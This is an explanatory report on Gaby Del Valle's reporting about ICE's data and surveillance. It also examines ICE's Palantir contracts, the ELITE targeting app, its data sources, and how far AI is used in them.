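# Gaby Del Valle's reporting on ICE data and analytics contracts, including Palantir

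## Who is Gaby Del Valle, and what has she reported about ICE's data?

Gaby Del Valle is a policy reporter at The Verge, an American technology news site, where she covers privacy, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) and the right wing of the tech industry. In 2023 she was a finalist for a Livingston Award in national reporting for "The most surveilled place in America", a feature on surveillance technology along Arizona's border with Mexico. Since Donald Trump returned to the presidency in January 2025, much of her work has been about Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the DHS agency that arrests, detains and deports people. She often writes about how ICE knows whom to look for and where they live.

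Other reporters uncovered most of the contracts relevant to that question, including those with the software company Palantir. Del Valle is strongest on individual cases, where she reports who was arrested, what the government would and would not explain about the arrest, and which private groups or companies may have supplied the information.

Del Valle wrote about the subject before Trump's second term. In September 2022, her article *DHS Surveillance Increasingly Targets US Citizens*, in the left-wing magazine The Nation, opened with Mattie Walker, whom DHS officers visited at home in Texas over a tweet about the Supreme Court's abortion ruling. A month later, she wrote in the same magazine about ICE's electronic monitoring of asylum seekers, which had grown sharply under Joe Biden even as ICE held fewer people in detention.

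### The agencies and the companies

ICE's Enforcement and Removal Operations (ERO) division detains and deports people. Its Homeland Security Investigations (HSI) division investigates crimes such as drug trafficking and child exploitation, though the Trump administration has told it to put immigration arrests first. Two other DHS agencies hold data that ICE can use. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) polices the border and questions travelers at airports. US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS) handles legal immigration, so it has the addresses of people who apply for green cards.

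Palantir sells software that lets an organization combine and search scattered records. The company has worked for ICE for more than a decade, under Presidents Obama, Trump and Biden, as Axios noted in *Palantir's partnership with ICE deepens* (2025).

Data brokers collect personal records from many sources, such as phone apps and utility accounts, and sell access to them, while Palantir, roughly speaking, supplies the tools for searching them. Buying from a broker can also let an agency avoid getting a warrant. In *A warrantless wiretap law is about to expire*, Del Valle (2026) reported that reformers want Congress to ban intelligence agencies from making such purchases, among other changes. The University of Michigan's *Understanding ICE Surveillance* (2026) treats all of this as one large system that also includes license-plate cameras and tools for breaking into phones.

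### Two short posts in March 2025

The Verge publishes both full articles and short posts, which are often a paragraph or two pointing to another outlet's story. This matters when citing Del Valle, because the facts in a post usually come from someone else's reporting.

In one such post, from early March 2025, Del Valle summarized an Axios report, based on State Department sources, about the department's "Catch and Revoke" program. According to Axios, officials were working with DHS and planned to use AI to review the social media accounts of tens of thousands of foreign students on visas. They also planned to search internal databases for students arrested at pro-Palestinian demonstrations since October 2023. Del Valle added that Marco Rubio, the new secretary of state, had been calling for such visa revocations since that month.

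The other post, based on a CBP press release, was about CBP Home, a phone app with an "Intent to Depart" feature. Undocumented immigrants, and people whose humanitarian parole the government had revoked, could use it to tell officials they planned to leave. Del Valle pointed out that the app was a reworked version of CBP One, which migrants had used under Biden to book asylum interviews. She read the new version as an attempt to frighten people into leaving, since ICE has no capacity to arrest, detain and deport an estimated 11 million people.

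That is a fair reading, but the app is also a source of data, because its users report themselves. A month later, ICE ordered ImmigrationOS, a Palantir platform meant partly to give the agency "near real-time visibility" on people leaving this way, according to Axios.

### How did ICE find Mahmoud Khalil?

On March 8, 2025, days after the Axios story on student visas, ICE's HSI agents arrested Mahmoud Khalil at a university-owned apartment in New York. The arrest prompted Del Valle's fullest article on ICE's data. Khalil, a Palestinian, had finished a graduate degree at Columbia University in December and had negotiated with administrators on behalf of the campus protesters. He had a green card, and no one had reported any criminal record.

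In The Verge's *The disappeared Columbia student is the start of a surveillance nightmare* (March 2025), Del Valle asked why ICE had detained Khalil and how its agents had located him. DHS spokesperson Tricia McLaughlin answered only the first question, writing that Khalil had "led activities aligned to Hamas" and that the arrest supported Trump's executive orders on antisemitism.

According to Khalil's lawyer, Amy Greer, who was on the phone during the arrest, the agents said they had come to revoke a student visa, which Khalil no longer had. When his wife showed them his green card, they said they were revoking that instead, which ICE has no authority to do on its own. If the agents meant what they said, they had Khalil's current address but outdated information about his immigration status, though Del Valle does not make this point.

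The obvious source for the address was USCIS, since Khalil had to register with it to become a permanent resident. Del Valle reported that the Privacy Act generally obliges agencies to protect names, addresses and biometric identifiers, but that USCIS may share information with other parts of DHS where there is a "mission need". A 2007 DHS memo gives the "highest priority" to sharing information on terrorism, homeland security and law enforcement. USCIS's policy manual still linked to the memo, but the link now led to a notice that the government was reviewing and removing content to match the president's orders. Del Valle could not establish whether the policy had changed. She asked USCIS whether it had passed Khalil's details to HSI. USCIS referred her to DHS, which did not comment.

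She also wrote that ICE may not have needed USCIS at all, citing a 2022 study from Georgetown Law. *American Dragnet* found that ICE could locate three out of four American adults through their utility records and had access to the driver's license data of about as many. Utility records reveal new addresses because people who move usually open a new power or water account, without thinking about the immigration authorities. The study said ICE could get nearly all of this data "warrantlessly and in secret", and concluded that ICE had become a domestic surveillance agency.

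The utility figure needs a caveat that Del Valle's article lacks. In December 2021, some months before the Georgetown study came out, Senator Ron Wyden announced that the National Consumer Telecom and Utilities Exchange, through which utility and phone companies pool customer records, had agreed to stop selling its customer data through the credit bureau Equifax. The exchange had been a major source of the addresses that brokers resold. "Three out of four" is therefore a good measure of how far ICE's reach had extended, but a less reliable guide to what it could buy in March 2025. The license figure does not depend on those sales, because licenses come from state agencies. As an example of how such records can be shared, Del Valle cites a 2018 lawsuit in which the farmworkers' group Migrant Justice alleged that Vermont's motor vehicle department systematically passed immigrants' private information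 to ICE. The department settled in 2020.

Del Valle thought ICE probably needed only Khalil's name to find him. Kathleen Bush-Joseph, an analyst at the Migration Policy Institute, told her that HSI could find an address, perhaps through a tool like LexisNexis, a large data broker, "if they still contract with ICE". This explanation is likely but unproven, since the article includes no document or official statement showing which database the agents used.

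Khalil's name, however, was easy to find. Canary Mission, an anonymously run website that publishes the names and photographs of pro-Palestinian activists, had listed him. Betar, a right-wing Zionist group, had written on X in January that he was on its "deport list", and said it had given the Trump administration hundreds of names. On March 7, the day before his arrest, Khalil emailed Columbia's interim president about a doxxing campaign (doxxing means publishing someone's personal details so that others can harass them) and asked for protection. Del Valle had already reported on the campus in *Columbia University has a doxxing problem*.

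She followed the court case in short posts. A New York judge barred DHS from deporting Khalil while his petition was under review, and the case then moved to New Jersey. In the spring of 2025, Del Valle summarized a 106-page ruling in which the New Jersey judge, Michael Farbiarz, found that the government's rationale was probably unconstitutional. The State Department had never explained whether Khalil's activism affected American relations with any other country. Khalil was still detained in Louisiana when she published that post.

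### The list of 5,000 names

In March, Del Valle could only suggest that private lists had steered ICE toward particular students. An ICE official confirmed this under oath in July, in a lawsuit that the American Association of University Professors and the Middle East Studies Association had brought against the administration over the student arrests. The official, Peter Hatch, an assistant director of HSI, testified for two days. *Right-wing orgs put pro-Palestinian students on an ICE ‘hit list’* (July 2025) centers on his testimony, which is the firmest evidence in any of Del Valle's pieces on how ICE chooses people.

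Hatch said that in March 2025 his unit received an urgent instruction to review a list of more than 5,000 people for possible deportation. To get through it, HSI moved analysts who normally worked on counterterrorism and cybercrime into a "tiger team" that dealt only with pro-Palestinian protesters. The list included both citizens and noncitizens, so the analysts first worked out who could be deported. They then researched individuals and wrote reports, while senior DHS officials pressed Hatch to go faster. He said HSI sent between 100 and 200 reports to the State Department.

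Hatch said at least 75 percent of the names came from Canary Mission, a private website whose operators and funders are unknown. On a list of 5,000, that is at least 3,750 people. The output was far smaller, between 2 and 4 percent of the names. Some of that drop may reflect the citizens on the list, whom ICE could not have deported anyway, rather than heavy filtering by the analysts. Del Valle does not say how many citizens there were, or how many noncitizens were dropped and why.

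ICE arrested Rümeysa Öztürk, a Tufts University student, after she co-signed or wrote an op-ed in the student newspaper supporting divestment. Court files show that the finished dossier on her contained the op-ed and her Canary Mission page, and that Khalil's contained news clips about the protests and his Canary Mission page.

ICE's dossier on a person could thus rest in part on a page that strangers had compiled.

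Del Valle did her own interviews for this article. Maryam Alwan, a Palestinian student who graduated from Columbia in 2025, told her that Canary Mission had baselessly accused Alwan and several friends of material support for terrorism. A graduate student who asked to be called J. said noncitizen classmates were withdrawing from activism for fear of deportation. George Wang, a lawyer at Columbia's Knight First Amendment Institute, which helped bring the suit, said the threat of deportation weighs far more heavily than doxxing ever could. Canary Mission did not immediately reply to her request for comment.

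Del Valle argues that private harassment had begun supplying the state with names. Hatch's numbers support this for the student cases. They offer little evidence about the rest of ICE's work, because having a special team read through a list of activists is very different from running software on millions of records.

### Palantir, briefly

Del Valle's only item devoted to Palantir in this period is a Verge post of two short paragraphs, *Some Palantir employees are worried about 'reputational damage'*, from around the end of May 2025. She wrote that Palantir had received more than $113 million in federal funds since Trump took office and was reportedly discussing contracts with the Social Security Administration and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). A former engineer said that employees were "raising questions internally", and some were uneasy about collecting so much data on Americans.

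The post draws on Sheera Frenkel and Aaron Krolik's "Trump Taps Palantir to Compile Data on Americans" (The New York Times, May 2025). The $113 million covers the whole federal government, not just ICE. Del Valle added that having Palantir's software in so many agencies might help Trump build a master database on nearly anyone in the country. Palantir rejects that description of its work. Members of Congress raised the same concern in a June 17 letter to the company, available on the Senate Finance Committee's website (2025), and demanded information about a searchable "mega-database" of taxpayer records.

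Del Valle appears to have written no full article on Palantir's ImmigrationOS or ELITE. ICE awarded Palantir $30 million for the ImmigrationOS platform in April 2025. OPB's *ICE shared Medicaid data it wasn't supposed to have with Palantir* (2026) describes ELITE as an app that shows ICE agents the addresses of people who may be deportable. Other reporters have covered the terms of those contracts.

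Del Valle (2026) comes closest to the subject in one sentence of *ICE is pushing Minneapolis underground*, a long February feature from the city during a DHS operation there. The sentence mentions a custom-built Palantir tool that ICE relies on to identify deportation targets. The description fits ELITE, but she does not name it. Her first-hand reporting was about the people under surveillance. Agents sometimes led residents who followed ICE cars back to the residents' own front doors, and the residents suspected that ICE had looked up their license plates. According to court filings, one woman lost her Global Entry privileges, which speed travelers through customs, three days after an ICE agent photographed her.

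### Surveillance you cannot see, and arrests that ignore it

In May 2026 Del Valle went to the Border Security Expo in Phoenix, a trade show where companies sell equipment to DHS. Her report, "The border is everywhere", argues that border tools and tactics have moved inland. Rodney Scott, the head of CBP, told the audience that border agents can pass what they learn from an interrogation to ICE "within minutes", and that this had led to arrests in houses far from the border. A migrant's phone contacts or family ties can become leads on people who have lived in the country for years.

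Babel Street, the company that interested Del Valle most, had almost nothing on display. It sells software called Babel X, which searches more than 52 social media platforms in over 200 languages and maps the links between accounts, according to an internal CBP document that the Electronic Privacy Information Center obtained. Del Valle wrote that an agent with one phone number or Instagram handle can look for a person's friends and relatives. Another Babel Street product tracks locations. The company pays app developers to include code that sends data to its servers, then sells customers access. In 2022, the American Civil Liberties Union found that DHS was buying location data from Babel Street and other brokers, which got around the usual need for a warrant.

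Federal spending records show that DHS has paid Babel Street more than $21 million since 2015, but most of the specific evidence in the article concerns CBP. Del Valle presents Babel Street as the sort of company ICE needs for work in the interior, but she does not show that ICE has a contract with it. Babel Street did not respond to her.

Two weeks later she published "Trump's mass deportations are only possible with racial profiling," which challenges the picture of an agency guided by data. The article draws on an investigation by The City, a nonprofit newsroom in New York, which examined court records of more than 1,200 arrests in the area between October 2025 and mid-March 2026. The City identified 430 street arrests. Latinos made up 93 percent of the people arrested, compared with 66 percent of the local undocumented population, and many were not the people agents were looking for.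 On Staten Island, agents looking for a 25-year-old Mexican named Julio detained two Guatemalans, aged 36 and 21, and then a 47-year-old who had walked out of the building they were watching.

Del Valle concluded that ICE's surveillance equipment is apparently far less effective than racial profiling. The records do not fully support this, because they come from people who challenged their detention in court and cannot show how often a database led agents to the right address. They do show that starting an operation with a name and an address does not limit whom agents arrest.

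Her June 2026 articles cover powers that extend well beyond ICE. One is about Janette Zahia Corcelius, a Minnesota labor organizer whose phone CBP seized at the Minneapolis airport, where HSI agents helped search her other belongings. CBP searched 55,318 devices in the 2025 fiscal year, up from 41,767 in 2023. Another, from June 11, covers the House's 218–198 vote against extending Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets intelligence agencies collect foreigners' communications without a warrant, including their communications with Americans.

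Del Valle explained that surveillance under Section 702 would continue through a lapse, although the law's supporters warned that it would stop. In March, the court that oversees the program had recertified it until 2027, and in 2008 the same court had held that orders to companies stay in force through a lapse. The proposal to stop intelligence agencies from buying Americans' data was the more relevant part of the debate for ICE. Section 702 doesn't determine whether ICE can buy an address from a broker, so the lapse didn't affect those purchases.

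## What has ICE bought from Palantir?

ICE's share of the $113 million in Del Valle's post on Palantir is hard to determine because some published figures give a contract's ceiling (the most the agency may spend) and others give its obligations (what it has committed so far). ICE also tends to add new work to an old contract instead of signing a new one, which makes it easy to count the same money twice.

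### FALCON and ICM

Palantir traces its work for ICE to fall 2010, according to the internal wiki page in 404 Media's *This Is Palantir’s Justification for Building ICE’s Master Database*. *New contract shows Palantir is working on a tech platform* (Mathews, 2025) dates the contracts to at least 2011. An early product was FALCON, a version of Palantir's Gotham analysis software modified for ICE, according to a 2022 notice on the contract-data site HigherGov. ICE used FALCON to track the locations of agents and targets during operations. Agents could also record details of the people they met and search federal and private databases, according to internal documents obtained by The Guardian and summarized by the Immigration Policy Tracking Project.

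ICE later bought Investigative Case Management (ICM), where HSI keeps and searches its case files. The Obama administration gave Palantir $41 million to build and maintain it in 2014, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Palantir Is Profiting from Trump's Ravenous Appetite for Deportations* (2025). Five years later, ICE wanted to spend another $49.9 million on the system without open competition. It explained why in its *Limited-Sources Justification* (2019), the document an agency writes when it gives work to one chosen company. ICE had already called Palantir "the single available source" in an older justification, which the Electronic Privacy Information Center obtained in 2018.

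In late 2022, ICE tried to replace FALCON with RAVEn, its own analytics platform. According to Palantir's wiki page, FALCON had almost 3,700 active users when it closed, and RAVEn had only a very small fraction of that number two years later. Palantir is not a neutral source, since it had lost business to RAVEn, but the DHS inspector general later made similar findings. Tang (2026), in *ICE cancels a $5 million to $10 million visa-vetting competition*, reports that HSI spent more than $150 million on RAVEn, and that agents in six of the eleven field offices the inspector general examined had largely stopped using it.

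Between the end of FALCON and March 2025, ICM was Palantir's only contract work for HSI. It ran under a September 2022 order worth up to $95.9 million, of which ICE initially committed about $17 million. Trade coverage such as Defense Daily's *Palantir Grabs $96 Million Renewal Of DHS Security Investigations Contract* reported the full potential value. HigherGov lists the order as "full and open" competition, though ICE received one bid.

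### Why reports give both $30 million and $60 million

ICE bought ImmigrationOS by modifying that 2022 order twice. On April 11, 2025, it added about $30 million for a prototype. On September 25, it added $29,898,236 for license renewals, operations and maintenance, according to OrangeSlices' *DHS ICE awards $30M Immigration Lifecycle Operating System (ImmigrationOS) sole source support*. The $29.9 million in trade reports from that autumn therefore covers only the second modification. The total of about $60 million in *How Palantir shifted course to play key role in ICE deportations* (2025), a Washington Post story in The Philadelphia Inquirer, covers both.

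The larger figures for the 2022 order include both payments. The order's ceiling rose from $95.9 million to $159.4 million, and the $63.5 million increase is close to the price of ImmigrationOS. HigherGov shows $139.3 million committed by late September 2025, and Voidly (2026), which republishes government spending data, shows $150.7 million by April 2026. Adding $60 million to either number would count ImmigrationOS twice.

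### How the April order came to light

The purchase first appeared publicly as a short entry in a federal spending database. 404 Media noticed it the following week and published *ICE Just Paid Palantir Tens of Millions*, quoting a line about "complete target analysis of known populations". The phrase is alarming but nearly useless, because it doesn't identify the populations or the analysis.

A day later, on April 17, the same outlet reported on leaked Palantir Slack messages and the wiki page, which described a six-month project to help ICE find people it had marked for deportation. ICE posted its justification the same day. It is unclear whether the leak made ICE post it sooner. By then Palantir had been under contract for six days, so rival companies learned of the work only after ICE had awarded it. Business Insider reported on the justification, and Wired followed on April 18.

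### What ICE ordered, and why only from Palantir

In ICE's *Investigative Case Management* (2025), the notice on the federal contracting site SAM.gov, the agency wrote that ERO "urgently requires" three capabilities:

- **Targeting and enforcement prioritization.** The software should streamline how ICE selects and arrests people, according to the agency's priorities. ICE singled out members of transnational criminal groups, violent criminals and people who had overstayed visas.
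- **Self-deportation tracking.** ICE wanted a nearly live record of people leaving the country on their own, connected to the prioritization system. It would use the record to allocate resources and report departure numbers.
- **Immigration lifecycle process.** This covers a case from identification to removal, with the aim of spending less time and money on each deportation. Palantir's wiki page is more concrete, and describes setting information about people in custody beside the available space in facilities and transport.

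ICE wanted a prototype before September 25, 2025, five and a half months after the start date.

ICE then had to explain why it could not hold a competition. OrangeSlices' *DHS ICE awards Immigration Lifecycle Operating System (ImmigrationOS) prototype contract to Palantir* relays most of its reasoning. ICE claimed an "urgent and compelling need", arguing that without the three capabilities it could not properly carry out Trump's executive orders. It also emphasized the violence of two gangs, Tren de Aragua and MS-13. The gang argument is the weaker part of the case, because a gang threat might justify rushing a tool that finds gang members but does little to explain why ICE urgently needed to count voluntary departures or pursue visa overstays.

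The case for Palantir in particular is better. ICM was already HSI's official record of its investigations, and Palantir's software already took in data from ICE, the rest of DHS and outside sources. The software also had an Authority to Operate, the security approval a federal system needs, which can take several months to get. After more than a decade, the company knew how ICE worked. ICE concluded that using any other vendor would cause "unacceptable delays".

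That is probably true if one accepts the deadline, but ICE chose the deadline, and nearly every advantage it listed came from earlier Palantir contracts. Palantir also had a head start from a three-week prototyping sprint at HSI's Innovation Lab before the order. Its wiki page says the sprint focused on locating people who already had final orders of removal. Palantir had also changed its position. The Philadelphia Inquirer recounts that during Trump's first term, the company said it would not work directly with ERO on deportations, and ERO was the division that needed ImmigrationOS.

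ICE referred to "multiple ICE, DHS, and external sources" of data for the system without listing them. It cited its enforcement priorities but didn't give the rules for applying them, so it is unclear how the system would rank a visa overstay against a violent crime, or whether software or an officer would do the ranking. ICE and Palantir later declined to tell the Post how many people ImmigrationOS tracks, which agencies supply its data, or what safeguards exist against mistaken identity.

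Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, told The New York Times that ImmigrationOS tracked border encounters, asylum applications and applications for benefits. Palantir said it does not track citizens who are relatives of undocumented immigrants. When Del Valle interviewed Kathleen Bush-Joseph about Khalil, Bush-Joseph wondered whether LexisNexis still worked with ICE. It still did in August 2026, when 404 Media's *ICE to Pay LexisNexis Millions for Data to Feed to Palantir* described new procurement records in which ICE planned to pay for continued access, partly for ERO, to LexisNexis data that it could feed into a Palantir platform.

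### The 2026 awards

On February 12, 2026, DHS signed a purchase agreement with Palantir worth up to $1 billion, though many headlines gave that maximum as the agreement's value. SiliconANGLE's *DHS awards Palantir up to $1B to deploy AI* (2026) explains that the agreement fixes prices and terms in advance, and DHS agencies then spend money through separate orders until 2031. The government's record, FPDS (2026), shows $0 committed on the day of signing. It also lists the agreement under both "Full and Open Competition" and "Only One Source". Palantir made the only offer. DHS did not post its reasons for choosing a single company until May 14, as SamSearch's *LIMITED SOURCES JUSTIFICATION DHS WIDE PALANTIR BLANKET PURCHASE AGREEMENT* (2026) shows.

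By then ICE had already used the agreement. HigherGov (2026) lists an $86.3 million order for one year of work from May 5, 2026, the day after the 2022 order's recorded end date. The description mentions "modernization" for ERO and an "enforcement case management system" but not ImmigrationOS, so a search of the spending data for that name would miss the order. The timing and the customer suggest, but do not confirm, that the order continues ImmigrationOS under a new label.

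ICE has also paid for a new version of ICM. In June 2025 it announced plans to buy the replacement from Palantir alone, this time after more extensive market research. It had held an industry day in 2023, asked companies for information in 2024 and received more than fifty responses, according to Biometric Update's *ICE advances sole source deal with Palantir for new surveillance backbone*. Palantir promised full deployment in ten months, while ICE estimated that competitors would need 18 to 24 months. The plans include a single store for all of ICE's law-enforcement data, called the "Icehouse". ICE issued the formal notice in January 2026 (SamSearch, 2026) and paid about $45.8 million in June, according to Tang.

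Together with the May order, that makes roughly $132 million in about two months. ICE had taken more than three and a half years to commit $150.7 million under the 2022 order.

The latest addition has no published price. *ICE scraps visa vetting system recompete in favor of Palantir Foundry* (Kimery, 2026) reports that in October 2026 ICE dropped plans to put the system that tracks visa screening out to bid and decided to move it to Foundry, another Palantir product. ICE had expected the canceled contract to cost $5 million to $10 million over five years. Tang notes that ICE's five-page justification contains no cost, no schedule and no evaluation of why it chose Palantir. ICE was still working out which contractors could carry out the move, so Palantir's share is unknown. In 2022 the DHS inspector general found faults in the screening records, with 13 of 120 sampled visa files not adequately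 supporting the analysts' conclusions.

USCIS, the agency that issues green cards, became a Palantir customer in late October 2025. The contract was worth less than $100,000 and paid for "Phase 0" of a platform called VOWS, short for "vetting of wedding-based schemes". Mathews, who found the contract, thought the platform was probably aimed at marriage fraud. Palantir would not comment and USCIS did not reply.

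The sum is small, but USCIS, which may have supplied Khalil's address, has been working closely with ICE. USCIS officers referred 42 cases to ICE during a nine-day operation around Minneapolis in September 2025. The contract does not show that VOWS sends information to ICE, or that Palantir can combine it with ICE's systems.

### How far the records go

Procurement records are good evidence of who paid whom, how much and when, and of what an agency said it wanted. The records for the April 2025 order show that ICE committed about $30 million to Palantir for the three functions, with a deadline, but they cannot show that Palantir delivered all three or that any of them worked.

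In the notice for the September renewal, ICE described ImmigrationOS as "currently being deployed". The trade press article *Palantir Lands ICE Contract for ImmigrationOS Support* (Jamison, 2025) described it as "currently used" by ERO, which is a stronger claim. ICE paid for maintenance on the day the prototype was due, so there was presumably something to maintain, but the notice does not indicate how much of the original order that was.

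Sources and leaks provide better evidence that Palantir delivered the software. In December 2025 the Post reported, partly from anonymous sources who knew the project, that ImmigrationOS was helping ICE track and deport people faster. ICE officers were also using ELITE, Palantir's app for finding people to arrest. The April 2025 notice does not mention ELITE, and 404 Media revealed its existence only in January 2026. *ICE Gave New Hires Access to Restricted Info on Palantir App* (Loftus, 2026) reports that by September 2026 ICE had given new recruits access to restricted information in the app before they passed background checks. This is strong evidence that Palantir delivered a working targeting tool, but the evidence that it delivered the self-deportation tracker and the deportation-logistics software is much weaker.

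Contract records are least useful for tracking changes in how a system is used, because an agency can put a system it already owns to a new purpose without buying anything. *ICE Is Reportedly Putting ICE Observers, Protesters in a Palantir Database* (McKay, 2026), citing Wired, describes a proposed class action in Maine alleging that DHS agents compiled dossiers on people who watched ICE operations and stored them in ICM. The court has not yet tested that claim. If it is true, ICE needed no new contract to store the dossiers, so no spending database would have shown the change.

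## How do the tools choose and find people, and what part does AI play?

The best public account of how ICE officers use Palantir's software comes from a leaked user guide for ELITE, the app for finding people to arrest. In January 2026, 404 Media's *‘ELITE’* described the guide and sworn testimony from an ICE deportation officer, whom court records call JB. The guide doesn't name the developer, but a September 2025 addendum to Palantir's ICE contract lists a tool with the same full name. Palantir (2026) confirmed the connection in a March letter to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, describing ELITE as part of its recent "pilot" contract with ICE, presumably the order for ImmigrationOS.

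### One person's path through ELITE

A hypothetical man, Daniel, stayed in the country after an immigration judge ordered him removed. He gave one address to USCIS on an application and a newer one to a hospital that billed Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes. An old arrest warrant lists a third address.

ELITE combines such records into a profile. An officer who opens it sees Daniel's name, photo, date of birth and Alien Number (the government's unique number for each immigrant). The profile also shows a full address, the agency that supplied it, and a confidence score out of 100 for the address. The guide's two examples are 98.95 and 77.25. The score depends on where the address came from and how recent it is, though 404 Media gives no formula for combining the two.

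Daniel also appears as a pin on a map, which JB compared to Google Maps. Officers can filter the map by criteria such as location and "Criminality", then pick people one at a time or draw a shape around an area and see everyone inside it. They can also search for up to 50 people at once by name, date of birth or Alien Number. Another filter, "Special Operations", shows "groups of pre-defined aliens specifically targeted by Leadership for action", and officers are supposed to check with ICE's leadership about when to use it.

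If an officer puts Daniel on a list, a supervisor approves the selection and agents go to arrest him. The guide tells officers to confirm first that each person is deportable.

Officially, then, people make the decisions, but the map lets them choose a place first and then the people. Palantir denies that this is the purpose. It told EFF that ELITE finds the "likely addresses of specific individuals", such as people with final removal orders or serious criminal charges, and that ICE does not use it to look for places where many potential detainees live.

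JB's testimony is hard to reconcile with that. It concerned a raid in Woodburn, Oregon, in October 2025, when officers waited outside an apartment complex in unmarked SUVs, broke the window of a van and pulled out a 45-year-old woman. Her lawyers say the authorities arrested more than 30 other people in a "dragnet". JB testified that ELITE shows how many people are living in an area and how likely they are to be there, and that officers would choose "a more dense population" over a house with one pin and a 10 percent likelihood. JB suggested that officers had used the app to generate leads for this raid, though they had also run license plates in the area.

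Palantir may be describing what it built the tool for, while JB may be describing how officers use it. But a feature that lets officers draw a shape around a neighborhood would be of little use if the tool were meant only for locating known individuals.

### Where the addresses come from

The guide lists three sources of addresses: the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), USCIS and "CLEAR". CLEAR is almost certainly the Thomson Reuters database of that name, although the company, which has had repeated contracts with ICE, did not answer 404 Media's questions. The list may be incomplete, since the guide also mentions "integrating new data sources".

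*Enhanced Lead Identification and Targeting*, DHS's 2025 entry in the inventory of AI uses that federal agencies publish, also lists ICE's own Enforcement Integrated Database, criminal histories and warrants as data sources. The evidence that ELITE uses LexisNexis is weaker, because the Palantir platform in the procurement records that 404 Media found may not be ELITE.

The HHS addresses probably come from Medicaid, which HHS runs. Palantir acknowledges that ELITE takes in "limited data shared by other departments" under formal agreements. In December 2025, federal judge Vince Chhabria allowed health officials to give ICE certain details, including home addresses, about immigrants without lawful status in the states that had sued to stop the sharing. On January 7, 2026, officials sent ICE a Medicaid file on millions of people, including some in the country legally. Court filings show that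 the file also reached Palantir. NPR reported that ICE shared it with the company, apparently over a Microsoft Teams chat.

Palantir says it purged the file on the government's instructions. Chhabria paused the sharing of Medicaid data for immigration enforcement in late May, but in July federal officials admitted that they had accidentally sent ICE the same file again. A wider search found that half a dozen ICE users still had copies of the original. An HSI section chief, Alberto Briseno, told the court that it was technically difficult to promise ICE had found every version. These events show that ICE had trouble keeping track of the file, but not that the January file ever supplied an address to ELITE.

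### Did voter records reach Palantir?

Democracy Docket, a news site that covers voting rights, published two articles about internal HSI reports on the same day in October 2026. Knutson (2026), in *ICE shared voter data with Peter Thiel’s Palantir, new documents show*, wrote that ICE had shared voter data with Palantir. Knutson and Rivas (2026), in *ICE amassed millions of voter records in sweeping fraud hunt, documents reveal*, made a different claim, that ICE had "considered feeding" state election data into a system for locating people to deport.

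The key evidence is one line in a July report, where HSI wrote that data on voters in Missouri, Michigan, New Mexico, Connecticut, Georgia and Kentucky "are pending Palantir entry into" ELITE. HSI's Innovation Lab had already "enriched" the data, which usually means combining them with other records.

"Pending" means that no one had entered the data yet. Palantir might have had the files and not loaded them, or ICE might not have handed them over yet. The documents show that ICE prepared voter records for ELITE, but not that Palantir received them or that officers could ever search them. A day later, Turner (2026), in *ICE tried to share voter data with Palantir*, quoted an unnamed source saying that the data "was not and is not integrated into ELITE". That fits the July report, but it does not rule out that Palantir received the files. ICE and Palantir had not answered Knutson's questions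 when the article came out.

It is therefore safer to say "tried to share" than "shared". The records came from a DHS search for illegal voting by noncitizens before the midterm elections. For that search, ICE received 50.6 million records from the Justice Department, and Heather Honey, a senior DHS official, received another 48.4 million from "independent sources of information". As Knutson pointed out, voter rolls contain very little about noncitizens, so they would be a strange place to look for people to deport.

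### What counts as AI?

Articles about ICE and Palantir tend to call all of the software "AI". Some of it joins and searches records, some ranks them, and some uses language models (the technology behind chatbots) to read and write text. The evidence that AI is involved differs a great deal among the three.

**Joining and searching records.** According to OrangeSlices, ICE's justification for ImmigrationOS included praise for Palantir's software for giving each person "one consolidated record" and for searching structured database fields and free text. EFF had warned that the administration was consolidating all of the government's information into a "single searchable, AI-driven interface".

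ICE's description supports the word "searchable", at least for ICE's own systems, but not "AI-driven". Matching records is an old database problem that software can often solve with fixed rules, such as requiring the same name and date of birth. A wrong match can do serious harm with or without AI. If the software merged Daniel's records with another man's, Daniel's file could show a criminal history that isn't his.

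**Ranking.** In April 2025 Biometric Update wrote that ImmigrationOS "prioritizes targets using AI" and sifts immigration records, criminal histories and known affiliations. The ELITE guide uses only the phrase "advanced analytics", which could mean almost anything from a sorting rule to a machine-learning model.

ELITE's confidence score is the only ranking whose inputs are public. Palantir could have built it as a fixed table of points for source and age, or as a statistical model based on the results of past visits. Either way, it rates addresses, not people, so a score of 98.95 would not mean that Daniel is dangerous or even deportable. The known ways of selecting people are the officers' filters and the leadership's predefined groups. Software may also rank people by priority, but neither the published accounts of the guide nor DHS's inventory entry describes an AI system that does so.

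Feng and Stanley (2026), in *All the Ways Palantir is Assisting Trump’s Abusive Removal Campaign*, argue for the American Civil Liberties Union that the inventory "appears to significantly understate the scope and power" of ELITE. The entry doesn't mention the map or the dossiers, but the inventory is a list of AI uses, and ELITE could be a very powerful tool with only a little AI in it.

The evidence of AI is firm here because DHS acknowledges using language models. FedScoop noted that 2025 was the first year Palantir appeared in the department's AI inventory. According to DHS, ELITE uses commercial language models only to extract addresses from criminal records, such as rap sheets and warrants, where the addresses are hard to read and slow to copy out. This would apply to Daniel's old warrant. DHS says the system became operational on June 7, 2025, less than two months after ICE ordered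 ImmigrationOS.

The other acknowledged use of AI is for tips that the public sends to ICE online. According to DHS's *AI-Enhanced ICE Tip Processing*, the Palantir system has been in use since May 2, 2025. A language model writes a short English summary of each tip, whatever its original language, and recommends a category from a fixed list of HSI case types. Analysts see the summary before they read the details, and they can click a button to translate the full description of the alleged violation.

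DHS classifies this use as "not high-impact" and says it helps staff act faster on tips "recommended for urgent case categories", so the model has some influence over which tips get attention first. A bad summary could make a neighbor's vague suspicion sound like a fact. DHS's entry includes no error rate for the summaries or the categories.

DHS first presumed ELITE was high-impact AI, then decided it was not. Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026) quotes the White House budget office's definition, which covers AI whose output is "a principal basis for decisions or actions" with a significant effect on rights or safety. DHS put 35 of its law-enforcement uses in that category. It excluded ELITE, saying that the AI's output is "limited to normalized address data" and that officers check it before acting.

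The first reason is weak, because an address determines whose door agents knock on. The second is better, but its strength depends on how carefully officers check the extracted addresses, and the entry does not include the share they reject.

### Did ICE order an AI system?

ICE did not mention AI in its public notice for ImmigrationOS. The term also does not appear in the long passages of the justification that OrangeSlices reproduced. Those passages are about consolidated records, searches and the steps for reviewing a case.

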